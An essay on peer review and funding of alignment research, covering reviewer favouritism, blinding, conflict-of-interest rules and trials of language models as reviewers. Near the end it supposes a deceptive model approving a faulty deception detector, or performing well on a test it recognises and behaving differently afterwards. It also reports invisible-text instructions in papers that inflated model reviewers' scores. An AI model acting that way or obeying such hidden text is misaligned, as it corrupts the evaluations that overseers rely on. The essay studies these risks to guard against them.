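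Reviewers' reasons are harder to count than the signals in a model. Three reviewers may raise the same objection because they all heard it from one person, and a reviewer who copied a score may invent a reason for it. Written reasons at least let a reader notice this. For the interpretability paper, "the detector fails when the model's answers are short, as I found by running it on 50 examples" adds new evidence, while "others have raised concerns about the method" only passes on other people's opinions.

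Boudreau notes in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* that researchers have done little causal work on peer review in general. None of these remedies has been tested on alignment research. A funder could run a trial at little cost. It could assign four evaluators to each of 100 proposals, show a random half of the evaluators their colleagues' real scores, and let everyone revise. That is about as many reviews as in the medical trial, enough to measure how much evaluators change their scores. If the evaluators also forecast concrete results, the funder could compare the two groups' Brier scores after a year or two to learn whether seeing the other scores had made them more accurate.

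## Do reviewers favour their own circle?

A reviewer who doesn't see other reviewers' scores may still know who wrote the paper. In a small field, the reviewer and an author may have shared an office, a supervisor or a grant. In-group reviewing is review by people who share the authors' network, school of thought or funder. Many researchers suspect that it leads to favouritism.

Suppose a reviewer gives the theoretical agenda from the earlier examples 8 out of 10, when most people would give it 6. The reviewer may be a friend of the author, already accept the agenda's assumptions, be impressed by a famous name, or understand the work better than others. Only better understanding would make the 8 more trustworthy. The other three explanations need different remedies, since excluding the author's friends or hiding the author's name does nothing about shared assumptions.

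### Friends and colleagues

The best-known evidence on personal ties is *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997), which analysed the scores of 114 applicants for 20 fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council. The council had refused to release the scores until a court ruled that they were official documents. Committees of five reviewers had scored each applicant from 0 to 4 for competence, relevance and methods.

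Wennerås and Wold found that applicants affiliated with a committee member received competence scores 0.22 points higher than other applicants of the same sex with similar publication records. The council multiplied each reviewer's three scores together, so an extra 0.22 points for competence would raise the product from 15.6 to 17.0 for an applicant who otherwise scored 2.5 on all three.

The council did not let reviewers score applicants they were affiliated with, so the bonus came from the other committee members. They may have been doing their colleague a favour. But affiliated applicants also had better publication records on average, and may have had other strengths that a count of journal articles doesn't measure. There were only about 14 affiliated applicants, too few to settle the question.

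The study is better known for finding that women had to be about two and a half times as productive as men to get the same competence score. In *Do women academics need to work 2.4 times harder to succeed?*, Sandström reports that this effect largely disappears after allowing for differences between committees and fields. Sandström's data record, *Reproducibility* (2024), also describes several errors in the original dataset. Neither work examines the affiliation bonus, but the bonus came from the same data and statistical model, so it deserves some caution too.

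Other studies have found similar favouritism. A study of a later round of the Swedish competition found a 15 per cent bonus for applicants who shared an affiliation with a reviewer, according to *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018). Korean grant reviewers were slightly more generous to people from their own institutions, past or present, and Italian promotion committees favoured colleagues and co-authors.

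### Shared schools of thought

In all those cases, reviewers had to predict how well somebody would do, and knowing the person might have helped them. Teplitskiy and colleagues instead studied reviews of finished work, using 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE*, which asks reviewers whether the science is valid, not whether it is new or important.

The study measured the distance between each reviewer and author in the network of co-authors. Co-authors are one step apart, and people who only share a co-author are two steps apart. On a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept), reviewers gave scores about 0.11 points higher for each step closer they were to the author. A co-author would therefore give about 0.22 points more than someone three steps away. This difference is small compared with the ordinary disagreement between reviewers, whose reliability was only 0.19, but averaging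 more reviews from the same circle won't remove it.

Reviewers who were co-authors of the author's co-authors were more favourable than reviewers further away in the network, although neither group had much to gain from helping the author. Teplitskiy and colleagues infer that researchers close in the network tend to share views about theory and method, and so find one another's work more convincing. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because someone two steps away may also know the author personally. The study also had no separate measure of quality, so it cannot show whether close reviewers were too generous or distant ones too harsh. Likewise, if an outsider scores an alignment agenda lower than an insider does, the outsider's score could be the biased one.

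Authors and editors can bring in close reviewers without meaning to. Authors tend to nominate reviewers near them in the network. Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably*, found that nominated reviewers gave much higher scores in the same section of *PLOS ONE*. Sarigöl, Garcia and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the effect of editor–author relations on manuscript handling times*, studied more than 100,000 of the journal's articles and found that editors handled papers by their past collaborators more often than chance would predict, and accepted them faster. The faster acceptance doesn't prove leniency, since an editor may know straight away whom to ask to review familiar work.

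### Famous authors

Famous authors can benefit even if they have never met the reviewer. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly divided the reviewers of a conference on web search and data mining into two groups. Each paper went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and affiliations and two who could not.

Seeing authors' names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from a top university and 2.10 for papers from a top company. For example, if a reviewer who can't see names would recommend 30 per cent of a famous author's papers, a reviewer who can see them would recommend about 41 per cent.

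Some of this difference may come from which reviewers got which papers. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted, and those who could see authors' names bid for 22 per cent fewer papers and favoured those from top institutions. A reviewer who admired an author's earlier work could therefore have bid for the new paper. Tomkins and colleagues also ended the experiment before the reviewers' discussions, so the experiment doesn't show how many acceptances would have changed.

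In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) avoided the bidding problem by having hundreds of people review one paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote the paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute, and both helped run the experiment. A finance journal's editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, so reviewers could learn an author's name only from the manuscript, if at all.

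| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

Source: Huber and colleagues.

Few of these reviewers can have known Smith personally, and their reports were anonymous, so they could not have been trying to please him. More likely, they assumed that a laureate's paper would be good. Smith's name even raised their ratings of whether the data supported the conclusions, which they could have judged from the paper alone.

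The penalty for being unknown may be smaller in ordinary reviewing, where the invitation often names the author. Reviewers who knew the paper was Inoua's when they agreed to review it were milder, and their judgements no longer differed significantly from those of reviewers who saw no name, though Smith's advantage remained. The experiment used only one paper, and few pairs of authors differ as much in fame as these two.

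Other trials have been less clear. Tomkins and colleagues describe one at the *American Economic Review*, in which Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers to be reviewed with or without the authors' names. Hiding names made no significant difference for authors at the highest- and lowest-ranked institutions, but those in the middle did better when reviewers could see their names. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that controlled experiments on reviewer bias are few, often cover a single journal or conference, and can reach incompatible conclusions. Still, the evidence on fame is stronger than the evidence on friendship, because reviewers in these experiments were randomly assigned to see names or not.

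An author's record is some evidence of how good their next paper will be. But a funder who looks at both the applicant's record and the reviewers' scores will count the record twice if it has already influenced the reviewers.

### Are experts kinder to their own subject?

In an experiment with hidden names, Boudreau and colleagues (2016) found that evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, the opposite of what we would expect if they simply favoured work like their own. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* looked for the same effect in ordinary reviewing, using 1,450 evaluations of 725 biomedical applications by reviewers who knew who the applicants were. Krisch writes in *Tough Crowd*, a news report on the results, that the harshest critiques often came from the reviewers who knew their fields best. Specialists may be harsher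 because they notice more weaknesses.

This is compatible with the *PLOS ONE* result because the two studies looked at different kinds of closeness. Boudreau and colleagues measured how close evaluators were to a subject, while Teplitskiy and colleagues measured how close reviewers were to a person. Two researchers can work on the same question for decades and belong to rival schools. A specialist could also judge an anonymous proposal harshly but a co-author's leniently.

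Li (2017) found that NIH reviewers whose own work was related to an application were biased towards their area but also better informed about it. Li measured this relatedness by counting the panel members who had cited the applicant's work. According to Teplitskiy and colleagues, each additional permanent member who had done so raised the applicant's chance of winning by 2.2 per cent. Someone who has cited the work has probably read it and probably thinks the topic matters. A funder that excludes such people to remove the bias will also lose their knowledge.

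### How much knowledge is independence worth?

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends partly on the size of the panel. Suppose reviewers score proposals out of 10. Insiders understand the work, so their individual errors have a standard deviation of only 1 point, but they all overrate their own school's proposals by 0.7 points. Outsiders share no bias, but they understand less and their errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. If individual errors are independent, the average score of k reviewers has an expected squared error of

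0.7² + 1²/k for insiders, and 2²/k for outsiders.

| Reviewers | All insiders | All outsiders | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (mixed: 2 insiders, 1 outsider) | 0.82 | 1.33 | 0.88 |
| 6 (mixed: 3 of each) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 12 (mixed: 6 of each) | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With three reviewers, the usual number at a conference, insiders do best despite their bias. With six, a mixed panel is clearly better than either group alone. With twelve, the outsiders' errors have mostly averaged out, but the insiders' bias has not shrunk. These numbers are invented, and they overstate how well outsiders judge, since outsiders may well share a prejudice against an unfamiliar school of thought.

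The bias also does no harm when insiders compare two agendas from their own school, since overrating both by 0.7 points leaves their order unchanged. Theorists are therefore good judges of which theoretical agenda to fund, even though they are poor judges of whether the money should go to theory or to interpretability.

*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) gives a reason to expect insiders to be overconfident as well. It argues that as scientists share more data, methods and collaborators, they understand and trust one another's findings more, but those findings become less likely to replicate. If so, a close-knit field's confidence in its results is weaker evidence that they are right than the same confidence among scientists who work independently.

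### Who reviews whom in alignment?

The same people often do alignment research, review it and fund it. The Long-Term Future Fund planned to have MIRI assess some of its grants while also funding MIRI. Many respondents to the 2025 survey probably rated areas they worked in.

The Alignment Journal has ties of this kind too. Its first-year funding comes from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, with extra support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also supports MIRI and FAR AI, whose researchers are potential authors. One senior editor, Vanessa Kosoy, leads a theoretical research agenda, and another, Benjamin Van Roy, leads a team at Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, an adviser to the journal, was formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, which leads the Alignment Project.

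None of this is improper, and it would be hard to find qualified editors without such ties. But an author whose paper attacks an editor's agenda would want to know who will handle it. The Alignment Journal's early plans listed its conflict-of-interest policy as an open question. The advisers who may hear complaints against editors are meant to have no conflicts themselves, which helps an author who suspects unfair treatment and is willing to complain. But this doesn't settle when an editor should step aside, and an author may never learn of the unfair treatment.

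A school of thought can also influence which papers reach reviewers. The journal acknowledges that its topics are "naturally influenced by the expertise of our editorial board", and it expects the board to grow. The current board is fairly varied, and includes a theoretical neuroscientist and a mathematician who has also worked in algebraic geometry.

Some people inside the field have long worried about its isolation, as the replies to Shimi's 2021 proposal showed. The Alignment Journal's founders reply that traditional journals often lack expertise in the alignment literature or the problems behind it. They have a point, because a reviewer who has never considered why a capable AI system might resist correction could think the theoretical agenda addresses a question nobody needs answered.

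A closed circle would also dismiss good criticism by saying that the critic doesn't know the literature, so it is better to look at each objection. If an outsider has misread the definition, an insider can point to the line that was misread. If the outsider has read it correctly and thinks one of its assumptions is false, their unfamiliarity with the literature doesn't answer the objection. A mathematician can find a gap in the proof without knowing anything about alignment. The founders intend to recruit many reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, who could raise objections of this sort.

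### Declaring ties and hiding names

Most conflict-of-interest rules, like the Alignment Project's separation of its final panel from its sponsors, exclude the people closest to the applicant. Such rules are worth having, but the bonus persisted under one in the Swedish competition, and at *PLOS ONE* even people who had never written a paper with the author gave it.

A stricter rule could leave a small field without reviewers. Suppose sixty people besides the author can follow the theoretical agenda's mathematics. The author has written papers with ten of them, and each of those ten has written with a different five of the remaining fifty. Excluding the author's co-authors leaves fifty possible reviewers, but also excluding the people those co-authors have written with leaves nobody.

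An editor could instead exclude only the people with the closest ties and ask the other reviewers to declare theirs, including shared employers, shared funders and any public support for or opposition to the agenda. Publication records would miss many of these ties, because much alignment work appears in posts and people often collaborate without writing a paper together. Declaring ties doesn't remove bias by itself, but after enough reviews the journal could use the declarations to check whether reviewers with ties give higher scores.

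Hiding authors' names is the best-supported remedy for the effect of fame, and newcomers may gain the most from it. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covered 71 leading computer science conferences and 21,535 articles. Newcomers' share of papers was smaller at conferences where reviewers could see authors' names, after adjusting for each conference's size, age and reputation. The study was observational, so the conferences may have differed in other ways.

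The Alignment Journal shows reviewers the authors' names and requires a public preprint that carries them. Its founders call anonymity "hopeless in the age of preprints and LLM-assisted author inference". They are right that a determined reviewer could find the author. Automated methods from before 2017, cited by Tomkins and colleagues, could already identify 40 to 50 per cent of authors, and 80 per cent of those with at least a hundred earlier papers. But reviewers won't necessarily look up a name just because they can, so the journal could still leave names off the manuscript, ask reviewers not to search, and ask them after scoring whether they recognised the author.

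It would struggle to test on its own whether hiding authors' names worked. It would need about 290 reviews with names and 290 without, all of papers by famous authors, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in favourable recommendations from 30 to 41 per cent. A large conference could run that trial much sooner.

A funder has a better reason to show reviewers the applicants' names, because a research agenda's success depends partly on who carries it out. Reviewers could score the idea first without knowing whose it is, then see the names and score the team's ability to do the work. The funder would then know that the applicants' reputation could have affected only the second score.

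### Mixed panels and separate scores

Hiding names does little to stop reviewers favouring their own school of thought, because they can still recognise its assumptions in the text. A funder therefore needs reviewers from more than one school, like the six experts on the Delphi panel described earlier, and needs to keep each group's scores separate. Suppose three insiders give the theoretical agenda 8, 8 and 7, and three outsiders give it 4, 5 and 4. The overall average is 6, the same as for an agenda that all six reviewers considered fairly good. The separate averages, 7.7 and 4.3, show the funder that the two groups disagree and that the difference needs explaining.

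To find out why the two groups of reviewers disagree, the funder could ask everyone how useful the agenda would be if its assumptions were correct, and how likely those assumptions are to be correct. Adding more reviewers from either group would not explain the disagreement. If the groups agree that the agenda would be useful but disagree about its assumptions, they are divided by school of thought, and the funder has to decide how much to fund each. If they disagree even about its usefulness under those assumptions, somebody may have misread the agenda or missed an error, and the reviewers can reread the text to find out who.

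## Can language models judge alignment research, or check those who do?

Asking reviewers from several schools to score an agenda and explain their disagreements takes scarce expert time. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) cites a private estimate that researchers turn down nine in ten requests to review for UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder. Meanwhile, applications to 12 funders rose by 57 per cent between the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 and late 2025, according to *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding*, a post from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI). AI-assisted writing is probably only part of the reason competition has grown in Britain. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) notes that tighter budgets have also left fewer grants to apply for.

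AI systems now also do research themselves. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that took 166 AI papers from idea to finished manuscript without human intervention. The journal *Mirror* publishes only interpretability research that language models have carried out and written.

Funders and journals are therefore trying out language models as judges. Britain's metascience unit, which studies how the research system works, has supported AI-based measures of novelty and now wants similar measures of rigour and impact, according to Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026).

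### Do models agree with paid experts?

In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 57 working papers in economics and social science that The Unjournal had already paid experts to evaluate. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. Each model received the paper and the experts' guidelines in a single prompt. It had to write a critique and fill in the experts' rating form, which has seven percentile criteria with uncertainty intervals.

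Klotzbücher and colleagues then compared how different judges ranked the papers. GPT-5 Pro agreed with the human evaluators on overall quality at least as much as the evaluators agreed with one another. The best models also came close to human agreement on several other criteria. The two GPT-5 models cost less than a dollar per paper, while ODYSSEY paid about $300 for a human review.

Agreement about order can hide other problems. If an expert puts three papers at the 30th, 60th and 90th percentiles and a model puts them at the 65th, 70th and 75th, their rankings match perfectly, but a funder reading the model's scores would think the papers were nearly equal. The models did compress their ratings like this, and they did not consistently raise the experts' concerns. Some may also have been trained on the experts' opinions, since The Unjournal publishes its evaluations. Papers that experts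 have not yet evaluated will provide a cleaner test.

The bigger limitation is that the experts disagree. If two experts' scores correlate at 0.25, then by the square-root rule, a judge who perfectly tracked what the experts have in common would correlate with each of them at 0.5. A model that reaches 0.25 is therefore only about as good as one ordinary expert, and could still improve up to 0.5.

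A model could agree with experts more than they agree with each other while missing much of what they care about. If half of what the experts' ratings have in common reflects a paper's methods and the other half its significance, a model that judged only methods, without random error, would correlate with each expert at about 0.35. That is higher than the experts' correlation with each other, but the model's scores would contain nothing about significance, which is most of what a funder wants to know about an alignment agenda. The comparison is least informative for ratings of how much a paper advances knowledge, where The Unjournal's evaluators agreed so little that a model could match their level of agreement without agreeing much with anyone.

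### Scoring grant applications

Sandström and Thelwall studied 142 applications made in 1994 to the Swedish fellowship competition in which Wennerås and Wold had found favouritism. They translated those written in Swedish into English, removed personal information, and had several medium-sized "open-weight" models score each application's research question, its methods and the applicant's competence from 0 to 4. Anyone can download such models and run them on their own computers, which lets a funder keep proposals confidential.

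The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' average scores and 0.34 with one another. Google's Gemma 3 27b had the highest correlation with the experts' scores, at 0.33. That is 56 per cent of the correlation between reviewers, which must therefore have been about 0.59.

Gemma got this result from titles and summaries alone, so it can't have checked the methods in detail. It may have relied on topics and techniques that experts tend to like. But the comparison also somewhat disadvantages the models, because the reviewers knew who the applicants were and could see their publication records, which probably explains some of the reviewers' agreement. However, the models' training data may have included three decades of later research, which could have helped them despite the instruction to judge each proposal as of 1994.

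A larger study of recent applications found a similar pattern. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, tested six open-weight models on 2,267 applications to two British research councils. Gemma 3 27B again did best, with ten runs averaged for each application. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores, compared with 0.24 between reviewers. The gap was much wider for members of the final funding panels, with a correlation of 0.14 between the model and panel members and 0.38 between panel members. The panel members may have agreed more because they had read the same reviews.

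Yusuf suggests using models to pick out the weakest proposals for quick rejection, or to replace one human reviewer. How well the first use works depends heavily on how many proposals the funder rejects. Gemma's scores correlated with reviewers' average scores at 0.26. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a funder that let the model reject half of all proposals would lose about 35 per cent of those that reviewers would have put in the top fifth. Rejecting half at random would lose 50 per cent. If the model rejected only the tenth it scored lowest, the funder would lose about 5 per cent of the top fifth.

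### A funder that let AI reject half

CRANE, a UKRI-supported network of British cybersecurity researchers, opened a call for pilot projects in June 2026 with about £580,000 to award. CRANE (2026) told applicants that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment of proposals", and promised that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that an award panel would make the final ranking decisions.

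An AI "triage" tool then rejected half of the proposals before anyone had read them, as Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported on 25 September. Academics objected to this, and within ten days CRANE had agreed to reassess every application, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026).

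The academics had a good case. The call mentioned AI, but an applicant who read it would reasonably have expected a person to be responsible for each review. Proposals for the largest grants could run to 4,000 words, and applicants also had to supply a budget and a letter from their institution, which is a lot to ask if nobody is going to read the application.

CRANE's reassessment could also show how good the tool was, provided the new reviewers don't know which proposals it rejected. If the tool was no better than Yusuf's best model, and CRANE funds about a fifth of the proposals, roughly a third of those funded should come from the half the tool rejected. A much lower share would be evidence that the tool was useful.

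The Spanish foundation La Caixa uses models more cautiously. Sandström and Thelwall explain that two human experts take a quick look at its lowest-scoring proposals. The foundation rejects a proposal without a full review only if both experts and the model consider it weak. This has reduced the number of reviews only slightly, but a mistake by the model alone can't get a proposal rejected.

Salmon reports that UKRI included AI-assisted assessment among eight reforms it announced in September, while promising to maintain "the centrality of human judgement to funding decisions". The CRANE case shows why it matters whether that promise covers screening as well as final decisions. People made CRANE's final decisions, but only about the proposals that the tool let through.

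### Finding errors instead of giving scores

A model can be useful without scoring anything. AAAI, a large AI conference, gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review for its 2026 meeting one clearly labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation. Generating the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. The founders of the Alignment Journal, in a survey of the literature on such tools, call the conference's follow-up study the strongest field evidence so far.

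The study collected 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and organisers, who rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, with the biggest difference in spotting technical errors. The most common complaint was that the AI reviews were poor at judging novelty and significance. About 47 per cent of reviewers said the AI had caught problems people would struggle to catch, and 49 per cent said it had missed things people would notice. Only 14 per cent said it had changed their evaluation. The survey was voluntary, and a reviewer who finds an AI review impressive hasn't necessarily checked whether it is right.

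Results are worse when models are tested on known errors. Klotzbücher and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which even the strongest reasoning models found only a small fraction of the confirmed critical errors in a set of papers. Models have improved since then, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) found that recent ones still struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks and rated their own output above better human work. Overrating their own output is a serious fault in judges when models write many of the papers.

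Authors can also manipulate a model in ways that wouldn't work on a person. Klotzbücher and colleagues describe an experiment in which instructions hidden in a paper as invisible text substantially raised the scores models gave it. Reinstein and colleagues summarise a separate study in which models favoured papers that carried the names of prominent men or elite universities. An editor can fix both problems fairly easily by giving the model a plain copy of the visible text with the names removed.

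Models can check reviewers as well as papers. ICLR tried this in 2025 with more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews. A model looked for vague comments, unprofessional language and criticisms that the paper had already answered, then privately sent the reviewer suggestions. Of the reviewers who received them, 27 per cent revised their reviews. Evaluators who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89 per cent of the time. The reviews became clearer, but the experiment doesn't show that the conference accepted better papers.

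Allen-Zhu and Xu (2025) propose having a model settle disputes between authors and reviewers. They argue that writing a paper is harder than reviewing it, and that reviewing it is harder than deciding between two people who have each made their case, so a model could be a competent arbitrator before it is a competent reviewer. Their experiments used a single rejected ICLR paper, so the idea has had little testing. The Alignment Journal's founders consider it more promising for factual disputes than for disputes about importance, where experts often can't put their reasons into words.

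### What the Alignment Journal would automate

The founders' plans follow a similar division. They want a tool to check new submissions before reviewers see them, looking only for errors that an editor could confirm by reading a paragraph or two. Examples include a mathematical mistake and a failure to address a standard counterargument. At first, the tool would only report errors to the editor. If it proved accurate, the journal might let it return papers automatically, and authors could resubmit after considering the criticism and fixing any real problems.

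Starting with the editor is wise, because most of the tool's warnings could be wrong even if it worked well, and an editor can dismiss a false alarm in minutes while an author may need a day to answer one. For example, if one submission in ten contained a serious error, and the tool flagged 80 per cent of those papers and 15 per cent of the rest, only 37 per cent of the flagged papers would have a serious error.

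Models would also suggest reviewers. Some existing software matches papers to reviewers partly by who cites whom, so it can miss a mathematician who works on the same problem but calls it something else and has never cited anyone in alignment. A language model might find that mathematician. The risk is small, since the editor can ignore a bad suggestion.

The journal may also buy AI-written reports, at about $30 each, from companies that specialise in them. Reviewers would see a report only after submitting their own reviews, so that it couldn't influence their first opinion. Delphi panels keep first answers private for the same reason. People would still write the reviews, judge whether a paper matters and decide whether to publish it.

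### People reviewing AI-written papers

FARS provides evidence on people judging the work of models, rather than the reverse. In March and April 2026, volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 FARS papers. They scored soundness, presentation and contribution, checked for integrity problems and disclosed any help they had from language models. They considered some papers strong, but repeatedly found narrow experiments, weak methods and integrity problems.

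Each paper got only about two reviews, so these scores describe the collection much better than they describe any one paper. If the volunteers agreed about as much as journal reviewers do, with a correlation of 0.34, the average of two reviews would have a reliability of only 0.51. The reviewers also weren't all independent of the project, since two of the six people who developed FARS appear on its list of 55 reviewers.

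The system had already checked its own work. One agent (a model working on a set task) decided whether each proposal was good enough to pursue, another compared the experiment plans with the proposal, and the agent that ran the experiments assessed whether it had finished them properly. These checks may have stopped many worse papers, but Tang and colleagues' volunteers still found recurring faults in the papers that passed. The papers cover 67 topics across AI and machine learning, so these faults are only indirect evidence about AI-written alignment research.

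### Can a model find a flaw it shares?

Alignment research presents a further difficulty, because it is often meant to find faults in models like the one judging it. The interpretability paper from the earlier examples claims to detect deceptive answers. If its detector was tested only on outright lies, and not on answers that mislead by omission, a model that had learned to treat such omissions as honest might see nothing wrong with the test. A deceptive model could even have a reason to approve a detector that doesn't work. This second possibility is more speculative, but it is one of the dangers the research is meant to guard against.

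Running more copies of the model doesn't solve this, because they can all miss the same flaws. A model that always misses a quarter of serious flaws, and misses the rest about 7 per cent of the time, misses 30 per cent overall. Five or even five hundred copies of it together would still miss 25 per cent. If the same 30 per cent of misses were random, five copies would all miss a given flaw only 0.2 per cent of the time. Adding one human reviewer who misses half of all flaws, regardless of type, would cut the copies' combined miss rate from 25 per cent to about 12.5 per cent.

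Using different models should help more, but they can also share blind spots. In the Swedish data, the models agreed with one another more than with the experts. Averaging any number of models like these would raise the correlation with the experts' scores from 0.22 to at most about 0.38. We can't tell from the scores whether the models were responding to real merits that the experts overlooked. Either way, a funder shouldn't count ten models as ten independent judges, for the same reason that ten experts who learned from the same people may be worth only two independent experts.

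The best reply to these worries is that organisers can test models as often as they like, which they can't do with most human reviewers. The AAAI organisers had a language model plant errors in 120 published papers, which produced 783 altered versions. The share of errors found was 21 percentage points higher with their full reviewing system than with a single prompt. A journal could run the same test on alignment papers, mixing in unaltered ones to measure false alarms. If a model found 48 of 60 planted errors, its catch rate would be 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 68 to 88.

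However, a language model invented the errors in the AAAI test, so the test may leave out the mistakes that language models are worst at noticing. An alignment journal should ask people to plant some of the errors, and should include real ones that earlier models missed. It should also hide the altered papers among ordinary submissions, because a deceptive model that recognised a test could perform well on it and behave differently afterwards.

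Asking models to forecast experiments would test their judgement as well as their error-spotting. An organiser could give a model the design of an unfinished experiment, such as the replication of the interpretability paper, ask how likely it is to succeed, and later compare the forecast with the result. The experiment has to finish after the model is trained, or the training data may contain the result. In the Center for Open Science's competition, nearly all the models eventually did better than always forecasting 50 per cent. A stricter test would compare the model's forecasts with the usual success rate for that kind of experiment, and with alignment researchers' answers to the same questions.

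A model that passed these tests would deserve some trust on claims that somebody can check. For the theoretical agenda, an organiser could alter a step in the proof and see whether the model detected it, or ask the model how likely the definition is to produce a working test by 2028. But the agenda also rests on assumptions about how future AI systems will behave, and nobody can test a model on those in the same way because nobody yet knows which are false.
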